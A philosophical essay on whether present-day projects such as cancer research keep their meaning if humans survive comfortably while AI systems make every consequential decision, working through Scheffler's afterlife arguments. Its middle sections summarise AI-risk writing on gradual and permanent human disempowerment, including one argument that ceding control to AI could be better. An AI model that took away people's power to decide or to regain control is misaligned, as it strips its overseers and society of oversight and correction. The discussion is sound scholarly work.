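# If humanity survives but AI makes the decisions: would present projects keep their meaning?

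## The argument that present meaning depends on future people

Many people work towards things they will not live to see. A cancer researcher knows that a cure may be decades off, that other people will have to finish the work, and that most of the patients it would help do not exist yet. This does not normally discourage her. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argued in *The Afterlife* that work like hers matters to people partly because they assume humanity will go on after they die. If she learned that humanity was about to end, she would probably lose confidence in the point of her research, as most of us would in much of what we do.

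In the cases he used to test this idea, the future people disappear. Progress in artificial intelligence is a reason to consider a case in which they don't. Suppose that human beings go on living for many centuries after the scientist's death, and live well. AI systems run the laboratories, hospitals, courts and governments. The cure arrives, and her great-grandchildren receive it when they fall ill. But no human being has any say in which medical problems are tackled next, or in anything else that determines how a society develops. Whether her work today would keep the meaning it now has for her depends on what she was counting on the future to contain, so the original argument needs to be examined in detail.

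### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler takes for granted, as most people do, that other human beings will be alive after he dies. He calls this the collective afterlife, to distinguish it from the personal afterlife of religious belief, which he does not believe in. In his lectures, he examines how much depends on the collective afterlife. His claims are about "us", by which he means himself and anyone who turns out to share his attitudes, primarily people who do not expect to survive their own deaths.

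He begins with a thought experiment that he admits is crude. You know now that you will live out a normal life span, but that thirty days after your death a giant asteroid will hit the Earth and destroy it. How would you live in the meantime?

Most people, he thinks, would be dismayed by the news, and few would shrug it off because they will be dead by then. If he is right, we care about more than our own experiences, since we won't live to experience the collision. Few would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and injustice to decide whether the collision was good on balance. Valuing something comes very close to wanting it to last, and the collision would end everything that anyone values.

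On Scheffler's account, valuing something takes more than believing it is good. A scientist who values her research is also open to delight or disappointment at how it goes, feels that these emotions are fitting, and treats facts about the research as reasons to act. Her research is a project, a lasting undertaking that a person or group values and pursues. It can come to matter less to her in more than one way. She may see less reason to continue it, stop caring how it turns out, or stop believing that it was worth doing at all.

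Cancer research seems vulnerable for two reasons. Its success may be far in the future, and the asteroid would leave too little time to reach it. Its value also lies mainly in sparing large numbers of people over a long period, so even a cure found tomorrow would do good only briefly. Either feature is enough to put a project at risk, and a great many projects have at least one, including most research in science and technology, much political activism, institutional reform, constructing buildings, and protecting the environment. Raising a family is also at risk, since few people would want a child who would outlive them by a month at most.

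One might object that this shows nothing new, since no sensible person pursues a goal she knows is out of reach, and the asteroid puts the cure out of reach. Scheffler accepts the point about rationality but thinks it overlooks something odd. People happily pursue goals they expect others to reach after they die. The scientist's motivation largely survives the prospect of her own death, but it would not survive the prospect of everyone else's.

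He also considers the worry that many things, such as oxygen, are causally necessary for us to care about anything. A mineral deficiency might drain all our interest in life, but we would not conclude that the mineral matters more to us than our own survival. He replies that the deficiency would merely cause us to lose interest, whereas we would see the end of humanity as a *reason* for things to matter less. The same distinction applies to a future run by AI systems. People might well find that prospect dispiriting, and some already do, but their low mood proves little about the value of their work. The question is whether something in the prospect would justify that mood.

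### The infertility scenario

One problem with the asteroid as a test is that it kills everyone you love who is still alive a month after your death, suddenly and in most cases early. Horror at this might be strong enough to explain the whole reaction, in which case the experiment would show only that we care about our families and friends.

Scheffler therefore turns to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). Human beings have become infertile, and no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Humanity will die out as its youngest members grow old and die. This infertility scenario doesn't shorten the life of anyone now alive. It changes only whether more people will come into existence. If the prospect still appals us, the reason cannot be that our loved ones would die early. There is also no identifiable person to grieve for, because the missing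 people never existed.

He acknowledges that the control is imperfect. Nations, religions and traditions would also die out sooner than they otherwise would, so part of the distress could still come from loyalty to a particular group rather than concern for humanity as such. The cancer example helps here because a researcher's interest in a cure has no obvious tie to any one group.

In the novel, the infertile world sinks into apathy. The British government promises its citizens freedom from boredom but has trouble delivering it. It opens pornography shops in the hope of keeping sexual interest alive in case fertility returns. The main character, an Oxford don, tries hard to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but seldom does. Scheffler finds the main lines of this picture plausible, though he does not treat it as evidence. He claims only that it comes from a novelist who thought hard about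 the case and wanted readers to believe her. He uses it to sort the projects that would be under threat into four kinds.

Some projects, like cancer research or finding better ways to make buildings safe in earthquakes, have distant goals that the end of humanity would thwart. Others need an audience. A novelist or a historian usually writes with readers in mind, if only imagined ones, and there would soon be no readers. A third kind of project keeps a tradition going. Scheffler describes those who take part in a tradition as custodians of values that will someday belong to their successors, the people who live after them and inherit their projects. Without successors, all such efforts end in defeat. The last kind, which is similar, is work for the survival and flourishing of a particular nation or community.

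He suspects that the damage might extend to things that seem not to depend on the future, such as reading a novel, understanding physics, walking in the country or eating an excellent meal. He reasons, tentatively, that we think of these as parts of a good human life, and that we may think of a human life as having a place in a long chain of generations. If that chain were about to break, we could not be sure that these things would still offer what they offer now. He expects individuals to differ a good deal on this, and his argument does not depend on this further claim.

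The argument does need what he calls the afterlife conjecture, the claim that people who faced the infertility scenario would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from many of them. He argues that the conjecture is plausible, then stipulates that it is true and asks what follows. It remains a conjecture about how people would react to something that has never happened, and its main support is the reader's own sense of how they would react. Nothing in the lectures refutes someone who tries the thought experiment and honestly imagines carrying on much as before.

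Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet world leaders don't treat this as an emergency, and people still find their work worthwhile. For those now living, the infertility scenario differs only in that no new people will be born. If the conjecture is true, we would still see that as a catastrophe. It would follow, surprisingly, that in at least this respect the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

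Scheffler doubts that the people in the novel react as they do only because of shock. They grew up expecting humanity to last and then learned otherwise, whereas we have all known from childhood that we will die. A generation that had always known it was the last might therefore be as calm about extinction as we are about mortality, but he thinks such people would lack confidence in their activities from the beginning. He does not suppose that we need humanity to last for ever. A long and healthy run after our own deaths seems to be enough, since almost nobody gives up on homework or research because the universe will end in billions of years.

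The pattern also has exceptions. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship would keep much of its importance and might gain some, but friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and losing those interests might harm the friendship in ways that are hard to predict. Games are also an exception, for different reasons.

### Three kinds of dependence

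To say that what matters "depends" on the collective afterlife can mean several things, and Scheffler separates three theses.

The attitudinal dependency thesis is that many things would come to matter less to us if we lost our confidence that others will live on. The evaluative dependency thesis is that these things are valuable only if others really will live on, whatever anybody believes. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we have good reason to attach importance to these things only if others will live on.

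Suppose people in the infertile world no longer care about their work, and an all-powerful being offers to make it matter to them again. It could either restore humanity's future, along with their well-founded belief in that future, or give them a drug that makes them falsely believe in it. Either way, they would eagerly return to work. But few of us would regard the two offers as equally good. We would think that people on the drug were mistaken about what their work was worth, which suggests that we ordinarily accept the evaluative and justificatory theses as well as the attitudinal one.

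The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis, because both are predictions about people's attitudes. It supports the other two theses only indirectly, by suggesting that people tacitly *accept* them, and people can tacitly accept falsehoods. Scheffler acknowledges that in an infertile world we might lose confidence in our activities and be wrong to do so, because the activities would be as valuable as ever.

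Scheffler finds it implausible that people in the infertile world would be mistaken to lose confidence in the value of searching for a cancer cure or trying to keep a community alive. He is less certain about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who has planned a study of Bulgarian military history and who, in that world, can no longer see its value. The historian may be making a mistake, since the truth about those wars is as worth knowing as it was before. Or he may have discovered that the value of such research always depended, more than anyone had noticed, on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler is drawn to both interpretations.

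The theses raise three different questions about a scientist whose great-grandchildren will live under the rule of AI systems: whether she would lose heart if she knew, whether her work would be worth less, and whether she would be right to lose heart. If only her confidence mattered, it would be enough to keep the news from her, but most people would not think that this solved anything. So even an accurate prediction of widespread gloom about such a future would not settle whether work like hers would be worth less or whether the gloom would be justified.

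### The caregiver robots and the nonhuman persons

Two passages in the lectures come near to this case. The nearer of the two in subject matter concerns robots.

It responds to a cynical explanation of the afterlife conjecture, that people might see infertility as a catastrophe simply because it would be bad for *them*. In the infertility scenario, the youngest people alive will one day be old, with nobody to grow food, run hospitals or keep them company. Knowing this, they may be less willing to support their own elders, who may then be less willing to support theirs, and so on until everyone is affected. On this explanation, people would care about future generations only for the support they provide.

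Scheffler grants that this must be part of the explanation. To test whether it is the whole explanation, he supposes that the last generation has robots, programmed in advance, that will look after it to the end. If the cynical explanation were complete, the robots would fix the problem, and people could view the end of humanity as calmly as they now view their own deaths. He finds this incredible. It seems clear to him that the scenario would still be a catastrophe even if nobody's life were shorter or less comfortable.

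Like the rest of the argument, this rests on a judgement he hopes his readers will share, but it is one of the easier ones to accept. If it is sound, the meaning of present projects does not depend on material comfort, or at least not only on it, and pointing out how comfortable everyone would be is not enough to defend a future run by AI systems.

It does not follow that such a future would be as bad for present projects as extinction. The robots in Scheffler's example bathe and feed people who have no successors and, as far as one can tell from the passage, make no larger decisions. The scientist's great-grandchildren are themselves successors and have children of their own, but they have no say in decisions. Scheffler does not consider a case in which people keep both comfort and successors and lose only the power to decide.

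The other passage is a long footnote, the thirteenth of the first lecture, at the end of the robot example. In it he asks who exactly has to survive, a question he had passed over until then. He had been treating "human beings" and "persons" as the same thing, but many philosophers think that members of another species could be persons. He therefore imagines that human beings are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly appear on Earth at the same moment, and asks whether this would restore our confidence in the value of what we do. If it would, perhaps we need persons of whatever species. If it would not, perhaps we need human beings in particular. Or we may need people who share our values and try to carry on our traditions and ways of life, in which case nonhuman persons with our values might do as well as humans, and humans without our values would be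 no help.

He regards these as very hard empirical questions about how we would react. He thinks most of us hope that later generations will share our most important values. But we also want human beings to survive even though we know their values will change in ways we cannot predict and would not always like, so shared values cannot be all we care about. Nonhuman persons might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but he doubts they would seem as good to us as human successors. One reason is that people like to picture the future as a social world in which they would still have had a place, "like a party one had to leave early", and he does not think we could picture a world of nonhuman persons in that way.

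The footnote is about as close as the lectures come to the question of AI successors, but it is easy to read too much into it. The cases differ in the species and values of those who come after us, and never in whether they are in charge of their own affairs. If human survivors shared our values, loved our traditions and wanted to continue them, but had no influence over whether anybody did, they would still meet every condition as the footnote states it. They would be human beings and persons, they would share our values, and they would even *try* to carry on our ways of life, in the sense in which someone without power can try.

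It would be rash to take that as his verdict, because in all of Scheffler's main examples, humanity's survival and its ability to decide things go together. The asteroid and infertility each end both, while in the normal course of events our successors have both. So we can't tell from these examples which of the two we were responding to. The infertility scenario cleverly separates the end of humanity from the deaths of our loved ones, but we need another scenario to separate survival from control.

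### Sidelined humanity

*Sidelined humanity* means human beings who live on in comfort while AI systems make all consequential decisions. A decision is consequential if it settles how a society, an institution or a shared project develops, rather than mainly affecting the person who makes it. Sidelined people still choose what to eat, whom to live with and how to spend an afternoon. They may study medicine if it interests them, but they do not decide which diseases laboratories work on, what the law permits, or whether a university stays open. Influence over such decisions comes in degrees, and this is the extreme case in which humans have none.

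A similar idea appears in recent writing on AI risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which surveys the ways AI could end civilisation, treats the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as an outcome distinct from extinction. People might remain numerous and prosperous yet lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. To count as permanently disempowered, they must also have lost every realistic means of regaining that influence, for good. The paper includes this second condition because people often delegate decisions without becoming powerless, as when a patient leaves an operation to a surgeon but can still change surgeons.

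Sidelined humanity satisfies both conditions, although its definition mentions only one. Whether to take authority back from the AI systems is itself a highly consequential decision, so if AI systems make all such decisions, they make this one too. The paper's scale of human agency runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), and sidelined humanity is at 0. As the paper concedes, however, any such rating depends on a judgement about which forms of influence matter, which can't be settled by measurement.

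Other writers use "disempowerment" far more broadly. The essay *human empowerment in an ai society* applies the word to any loss of causal influence by humans or by values that humans endorse. That includes individuals losing agency, people forcing their will on others, and culture drifting away from its human origins. Sidelining is narrower because it doesn't affect private choices, and it can happen whether or not the AI systems share our values. They might share them exactly and make every decision as we would have wished.

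People could lose control of decisions without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In their account, economies, states and cultures now serve human beings tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. A government or company that needs people has to keep them reasonably content. Once AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, that need fades. Firms and governments hand over one role after another, because those that hold back fall behind those that do not. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to citizens whose labour no longer funds it. Losses in one area then make the others worse, since the companies that gain most from automation can spend their wealth on political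 influence and on shaping public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

This forecast is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped halfway, the handover might well stop halfway too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether a handover would be bad. It argues that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI systems with the right aims could do much better, so keeping control might be the grave mistake. This second objection matters for the philosophical question because it means that people might choose to be sidelined for good reasons, rather than through defeat or negligence. Their descendants might be better off in most measurable ways, but the scientist could still wonder what had become of the thing she was contributing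 to.

The definition assumes that people live in comfort, and writers on AI disagree about whether that comfort would last. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, makes the more hopeful argument that very advanced AI systems would have no motive to exploit human beings, because they would get nothing out of them, whereas farmers treat animals badly because they benefit from it. On this view, keeping humanity alive and well would take a tiny share of such systems' resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare would be enough, and systems that have learned from human writing may well pick up that much. As a comparison, the essay suggests that people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and was perfectly safe.

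Some readers of the essay were not persuaded. One called lasting comfort without any influence a very fragile equilibrium, because humans would die out if the AI systems valued them slightly less, and the systems would share power with humans if they valued them slightly more. Another repeated a well-known analogy. If AI systems built structures around the Sun to collect its energy, leaving enough sunlight for the Earth would be as small a sacrifice for them, in proportion, as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, and billionaires do not hand you a couple of dollars just because they could. Someone replied that people do spend a little on endangered species, and that a similarly small share of an AI civilisation's resources would keep humanity going. That may be true, but we, not the endangered species, choose the conditions in which we preserve them.

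Others expect the comfort to end. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and an ever larger share of real resources. Kulveit and colleagues also warned that the process could end in extinction, since human flourishing takes a lot of resources that could be put to other uses. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a tax on AI systems, argues that states that depend on AI revenue would lose the incentive to look after their people, as states that depend on oil revenue do. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it claims that most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is very doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are fairly rich countries whose rulers have spent a good part of the oil money on their citizens while giving them little political say, so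 they look more like evidence that people can stay comfortable for a while without much influence. Even that evidence is weak, because the rulers are human and still have to worry about revolt.

Nobody can settle this dispute now. If the pessimists are right, being sidelined would be a stage on humanity's way to extinction, and Scheffler's argument would apply without changes. His argument faces a harder case if people's comfort lasts.

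## The view that living human successors are enough

The simplest response to a comfortable future run by AI systems is that it would take nothing away from the scientist's work. Her great-grandchildren are alive, and when they fall ill they recover, thanks partly to her. On this response, the existence view, present projects keep their meaning as long as human successors live on, whether or not those successors shape anything. *Shaping* means making a difference, by one's own judgement, to whether and how an inherited project continues. Scheffler does not state the existence view, but much of what he says points towards it.

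### What births would restore

An essay from the John Templeton Foundation quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who concludes that what unsettles us about the infertile world is just "the not-coming-to-be of mere strangers". If their absence is all that unsettles us, their existence should be enough to remove the worry. Kolodny's phrase puts no condition on what the strangers go on to do, so they don't have to be researchers or citizens with a vote.

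A choice that Scheffler credits to Kolodny also supports this view. Suppose you could either die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live to old age and have humanity die out when you do. Anyone who picks the shorter life gives up years of their own so that people they will never meet can exist. They aren't doing it to avoid loneliness, since they would have company to the end either way. Most of them would probably make this choice without first asking how those people will be governed.

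The best support for the existence view is Scheffler's remark that we want humanity to survive even though we would not welcome every change in its values. Suppose the scientist learned that people in the twenty-third century will consider medicine a form of vanity and let the laboratories close. She would be sorry, but she would hardly conclude that those people might as well not exist. We seem to accept that our successors may do what they like with what we leave them. If we don't insist that they continue our projects, it is hard to see why we should insist that they, rather than AI, make the decision.

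That last step doesn't follow, however. We may accept the closing of the laboratories *because* our successors would have decided for themselves to close them, as we decided for ourselves to give up alchemy. In that case, their freedom to decide is part of what we care about, and sidelined people don't have it. Scheffler's remark is consistent with either reading. It counts against the view that our projects need obedient heirs, but it doesn't show that they would keep their meaning if our heirs decided nothing.

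Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers another way to reach the existence view. He takes Scheffler's main idea to be that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the well-being of later people. Metz argues that our attachment to humanity's future matters, rather than our contribution to it. Similarly, parents stay attached to grown children who no longer need their help, and that attachment remains important in their lives. If our tie to later generations is like that, the scientist doesn't need them to take up her work. But this seems more convincing about the meaning of a whole life than about the meaning of a project. She could be devoted to humanity's future and still think a particular experiment was a waste of time.

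### Four reasons for caring about future generations

Scheffler returned to the subject in a second book, *Why worry about future generations?* (2018), which sets out four kinds of reason for caring about the people who come after us: reasons of love, valuation, reciprocity and interest. All four arise from things we already value and from our disposition to preserve those things. They give us reason to want the chain of human generations to continue indefinitely "under conditions conducive to human flourishing".

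Sidelined humanity can meet the existence view's condition that the chain of generations continue. *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (Crocker 2021) quotes Scheffler's account of the chain as a succession in which each generation produces the next in the familiar way, and sidelined people still have children. The condition about flourishing is harder to apply. Sidelined humanity flourishes if health, affection, learning and pleasure are enough, but not if a people must run its own affairs to flourish. Choosing the second definition would refute the existence view by definition alone, and we would learn very little. It is more useful to consider the reasons one at a time.

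Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself. Scheffler quotes with approval the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who admitted to a strong, "unprincipled" preference for human life to continue and thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a qualified version of this idea. It uses our reactions to a series of possible futures to argue that we care directly about humanity's survival and flourishing, and that this concern deserves to be called love. Love doesn't usually depend on the loved one's influence, so sidelined people who are human, descended from us and doing well seem to be enough to satisfy this attachment.

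But whether living successors are enough depends a lot on what we love about humanity. Wallace, who develops the idea from Scheffler's book, argues that we love a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, and not only a biological species. *‘Humanity’* makes the related point that few people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all the humans alive, and that we talk about it almost as if it were a corporate body. Wallace compares this with the view of the philosopher Johann Frick, who includes our sense of history, our cultural traditions and the relationships between parents and children in what is valuable about humanity. People could have all of these even if AI made the decisions. But Wallace also mentions Nietzsche's worry that social conditions that satisfy most people's basic needs might be bad for real cultural achievement. Someone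 who loved humanity in this richer sense would want to know whether people in a comfortable future run by AI still produced good literature.

Crocker imagines aliens kidnapping the residents of Kathmandu or Calgary and raising their descendants in total ignorance of human culture. We might still love these descendants as members of our species and wish them well. But Crocker thinks Scheffler's other reasons for caring about them would lapse, because they would not share our projects, outlook or hopes. If that is right, later people must inherit something from us as well as being human and alive. The existence view can easily accept this amendment, because people sidelined by AI would still grow up with our languages, books and songs, though they would lack control over what happens to them.

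Reasons of valuation concern the things we value besides humanity. Greaves's review, *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, repeats some of Scheffler's examples, including beautiful singing, intimate friendship, family celebrations, hilarious jokes and gestures of kindness. All of these would disappear with us, and so would valuing itself. Scheffler therefore writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value", a line quoted by Meijers and Wolters (2020) in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*. If humanity survived but AI made the decisions, people could still do all the things Greaves lists.

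That list is rather domestic, however, and people also value universities, courts and national parks. In his earlier lectures, Scheffler described valuing as a way of laying claim to the future by presuming to judge how things should go. Sidelined people could still make such judgements, but they might see excellent reasons to save a university library and be unable to act on them. Valuing something in this way is frustrating but familiar, since plenty of people now value rainforests they can do nothing to protect. So reasons of valuation mostly survive, with more frustration in public matters than in private ones.

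Reasons of reciprocity seem to fit the existence view, but they don't settle whether it is correct. Future people depend on us, and Scheffler thinks that we also depend on them. Meijers and Wolters distinguish two sides to this. Our activities are valuable only if later people survive, and we would be deeply distressed if they were about to disappear. Neither side requires later people to do anything for us. But the first assumes that their survival would be enough to make our activities valuable, and the dispute is about whether they would also have to take some part in those activities. Greaves regards reciprocity as an add-on to reasons of interest. That seems right here, so whether reciprocity supports the existence view depends on what we decide about interest.

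Reasons of interest are the biggest problem for the existence view. We have an interest in having worthwhile things to do, and many of these get their value from a future we won't see. Meijers and Wolters report three examples from the book. Long-term projects such as medical research connect an individual with a larger undertaking. People also want to preserve and enrich the human heritage. Projects that outlast us also help us to think better "about human societies and the possibilities open to them".

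Medical research would keep its meaning if its value lies in the patients it cures. The scientist's place in a larger undertaking is less secure. Scheffler says it matters to a philosopher that she is not "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary", and scientists presumably feel the same about their own work. The scientist has colleagues now, but after a generation or two no human would be deciding which of her results to follow up. In the heritage example, AI curators might preserve old paintings better than we do. People could still paint new ones, but they would have no say in what the museums kept or the schools taught.

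Projects that explore the possibilities open to human societies would lose the most meaning. Scheffler mentions a political philosopher who writes about the relation between liberty and equality. She could still try to get the matter right, if that is all she wants. But she may also hope to widen people's view of how they could live together, and if AI made the decisions, people would have no arrangements to choose between. They might still enjoy her book, but they couldn't act on it. Projects meant to inform people's choices therefore depend on successors who make decisions, unlike projects meant to benefit people.

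The existence view could be defended by arguing that the four kinds of reason are not independent. Meijers and Wolters suggest that love is arguably fundamental, since we would have less of an interest in humanity's survival if humanity did not already matter to us. Greaves goes further and argues that reasons of interest, unless they are merely selfish, reduce either to love and valuation or to the broadly utilitarian thought that the welfare of future people matters. Scheffler disagrees, and still writes of a variety of reasons in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2025). Either reduction would seem to help the existence view, because someone who loves humanity can be content with its survival even if people are sidelined, and a long, comfortable future would contain an enormous amount of welfare.

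But the reductions are about why we want later people to exist and do well, not about what those people must be able to do for a particular project to keep its point. Suppose the political philosopher cares about future readers purely out of love for humanity. She has still written a book for people with choices to make, and her love for them doesn't ensure that they will have any.

### The argument from ordinary powerlessness

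History also offers some support for the existence view. Most people who have ever lived had almost no part in the decisions that governed their societies. Kings, landlords and priests made these decisions for peasants and slaves, and until fairly recently men made most of them for women. Even today very few people have much effect on the distant future. Nyholm's *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die* begins with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. Nyholm points out that most of us never get the chance to affect later generations so clearly. Greaves adds that for most of history each generation left the next an Earth in roughly the same state, so powerful people may often have determined less than they imagined.

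We do not think that people led meaningless lives because they had no power, and we do not think less of their ancestors' work. A mason who carved stone for a cathedral around 1200 might have had great-grandchildren who were serfs, with no say in whether anyone finished the building, altered it or pulled it down. His carving does not seem to have lost its point because they were powerless. By the same reasoning, the cancer researcher's work should keep its point even if the researcher's descendants have no power.

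The obvious reply is that some humans were still making decisions. The serfs had no say, but a bishop and his clergy did, and they were also the mason's successors in building the cathedral. Even if most successors don't need to decide anything, the argument doesn't show that none need to. Similarly, most people in rich countries grow no food, but they still depend on farming.

This is logically correct, but AI systems would still make decisions in a sidelined world, just as machines might do the farming. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to explain why it mattered that the bishop was human. He may have regarded the serfs as little better than cattle, and a well-designed AI system might have treated both them and the cathedral with more respect. Or suppose sidelined humanity were given a hereditary king who settled everything on a whim. A human would then be in charge, but it is hard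 to believe that this would give the scientist back whatever she had lost.

A better version of the reply disputes the history, arguing that ordinary people were seldom as powerless as sidelined people would be. English villagers in the Middle Ages agreed rules for grazing and harvesting. Craftsmen changed the methods their masters had taught them, and congregations kept some customs and dropped others. These decisions were small, but they were consequential because they settled how shared projects developed. Rulers also needed people's labour, which gave people influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove. Power also changed hands over time. Serfdom ended, and many descendants of people without a vote now have one, whereas sidelined humanity would have no way to regain power.

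So history can't fully support the existence view. Some humans have made decisions in every generation, so the record can't show what a generation that made none would have done to the mason's carving. For the same reason, it can't show that human decisions are indispensable. It does show that people with very little power can have lives full of love, work and music, which is a strong reason to think that sidelined people could too. But the scientist was asking about the work she hands on. A line of research can survive when millions of people have no influence over it, as long as a few in each generation take it up, and until now there have always been a few who did.

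### Existence and agency in the infertility scenario

The existence view also relies on a thought experiment about infertility that may not support it. Infertility would end both humanity's survival and its power to decide, and births would restore both, because babies grow up and take over from their parents. The scenario therefore shows at most that existence and agency are needed together, not that existence alone would be enough.

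Hiller makes a similar complaint about another of Scheffler's conclusions, that the coming into existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Hiller thinks Scheffler's reasoning here is fallacious. It may go wrong because, in the infertile world, everyone now alive dies and nobody replaces them. Horror at the two together doesn't show how much each contributes to it.

A defender of the existence view can respond by changing the scenario. Suppose that after twenty-five years of infertility, women begin to conceive again. On the same day, everyone learns that AI systems will permanently make all consequential decisions for these children and their descendants. People would surely still celebrate. Schools would reopen, and the cancer researcher would have future patients to work for. Scheffler mentions that the people in P. D. James's novel lavish attention on dolls and pets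 because there are no babies, which suggests that they miss children rather than future decision-makers.

This is good evidence that the existence of later people matters to us whether or not they will have power, since the news is only that there will be people. It is much weaker evidence that their existence is enough. People who had expected extinction for twenty-five years would welcome almost any reprieve, and might well celebrate even if they heard that their grandchildren would be serfs. We would learn more by imagining that the scientist lives in the world as it is now and is told that her great-grandchildren will be healthy and comfortable but will never decide anything of consequence. She could reasonably go on looking for a cure, because they might need one. But a colleague drafting principles for how citizens should set the priorities of medical research a century from now would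 have no one to write for, because citizens would not be setting those priorities.

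## The view that successors must decide what becomes of what they inherit

On the custodial view, present projects keep their full meaning only if human successors can shape what they inherit, including by abandoning it. This applies to the cancer researcher much as it does to her colleague who drafts principles for future citizens, and to most people whose work will outlast them. A generation that closed the laboratories after thinking the matter over would meet this condition, but a generation whose laboratories were under AI control would not, however well they ran.

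The word "custodial" comes from Scheffler, but he did not originate the view. Several philosophers have argued that our projects need later people to do something with them. Some of their arguments require human beings who make decisions, while others require only that somebody, or something, carries the projects on.

### Custodians and heirs

Scheffler starts from the practical difficulty that death ends your efforts to preserve what you value. You can make a will, which he describes as a way of extending the reach of your agency beyond death, but one person's arrangements seldom last long. Traditions last longer. He defines them as human practices whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the lifespan of any individual or generation. Someone who joins a tradition becomes, in his word, a custodian of its values, and adds her efforts to those of many others, including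 people not yet born.

Sidelined people would still receive these values, and they might know and love the songs, the scriptures and the theorems. But AI systems would look after these traditions, because whether a monastery stays open and what a conservatoire teaches are consequential decisions. If a family trust paid every descendant a generous income for ever but never let any of them become a trustee, they might be grateful for it, but they would have no part in running it. Sidelined humanity would be in roughly the same position with every large tradition it had.

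This would trouble Scheffler only if part of the point of a tradition is that each generation takes over its care. His definition doesn't clearly imply that. On his definition, the purpose of a tradition is preservation, and AI systems might preserve a monastery better than monks who can't afford repairs. He also writes that we can think of our successors as people who will share our values, and people can share values without having power. But he calls traditions *human* practices and collaborations between generations. People who merely attended a liturgy that machines kept up would be taking part in it, but it is doubtful whether they would be carrying it on.

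His account of valuing as a claim on the future challenges the existence view more strongly. He observes that contemplating our own deaths is poignant partly because we recognize that we will no longer be able to act on our reasons for preserving what matters to us. In public matters, sidelined people would be in that position all their lives. They might see that an orchestra deserved saving but be unable to save it. That inability can hardly be trivial for them if it is part of what makes death sad.

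Scheffler could reply that valuing requires only a disposition to treat certain facts as reasons when one has to decide, and that people can have this disposition even if they never have to. That is true of one person, but a disposition that nobody had exercised for five generations would probably fade, and the orchestra's admirers would then be more like an audience than custodians.

So his account gives him grounds for thinking that sidelined people would value public things in a reduced way, but it doesn't commit him to thinking that our work would mean less as a result. For that, he would need to add that we count on later people to look after what we leave them, as well as to enjoy it. Many people who found schools or edit dictionaries probably do count on this, though someone who discovers a vaccine may not.

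### The wish to extend one's own agency

One explanation of why we care about later people is that they can do things for us after we die. The philosopher Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, argues that our projects are adaptations to mortality. One person can achieve very little in a lifetime, so people attach their efforts to things that will go on without them. They also want to leave traces that express who they were, such as children, paintings and tombstones, and not just physical remains such as hair samples and nail clippings.

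Altshuler borrows from Owen Flanagan the idea that death is bad because it stops us from expressing ourselves. A trace that goes on expressing someone would then give her a kind of agency after death. He combines this with Derek Parfit's claim that survival comes in degrees. After Parfit's death, other people would still have thoughts he had influenced and act on his advice. If survival consists in connections between mental states, some of these would remain, though not the most direct ones. For Altshuler, the collective afterlife matters largely because it offers this modest form of personal survival. He accepts that many readers will reject the metaphysics, but they may still want to survive through their works, whether or not that desire makes sense.

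His argument requires others to recognise traces and have further experiences as a result, but it doesn't require them to decide anything. The scientist's great-granddaughter could meet this requirement by reading the scientist's notebooks, even if she had never made a consequential decision. The reader doesn't have to be human either. Altshuler suggests that other species could provide a substitute for an afterlife, though a weak one because they would not respond to anything individual about us. An AI system that had studied the notebooks might respond to much more of what was individual about the scientist than other species would.

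If people mainly want to extend their own agency, free descendants get in the way, because they misread instructions, repaint the house and sell the land. An AI executor that carried out a dead woman's wishes exactly for a thousand years would extend her agency much further than her family would. So the wish to extend one's own agency doesn't support the custodial view, and might even count against it.

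But few people would be content with such an executor. Suppose a choirmaster could arrange for an AI system to have his forty favourite anthems sung every Sunday for ever, by singers who had no say in the programme. He would probably prefer that the choir, a century after his death, spend months arguing about whether to drop half of them, because that would show the choir still belonged to its members.

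### Projects that others can refuse

In a later chapter, *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) reports an argument from Simone de Beauvoir that explains the choirmaster's preference. Beauvoir, the French existentialist, was looking for a foundation for ethics while writing under the Nazi occupation. She begins with the problem that every action comes to an end. A project seems important while we are busy with it, but as soon as we finish we have to start on something else, and we may wonder why we bothered.

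Beauvoir rejects some grand purposes that might justify everything we do. People who serve God still have to interpret God's will for themselves. People who serve humanity find that human aims conflict, so working for some people means working against others. Her solution is that other people can take up what we do. Anything we achieve is only a "point of departure" that they can build on or ignore. An engineer builds a bridge hoping that others will use it, and a rabbi studies the Talmud hoping that others will continue to study it. On her account, this hope is part of committing oneself to a project. It also commits us to other people's freedom and well-being, because they can choose to take up our projects only if they are free and have their basic needs met.

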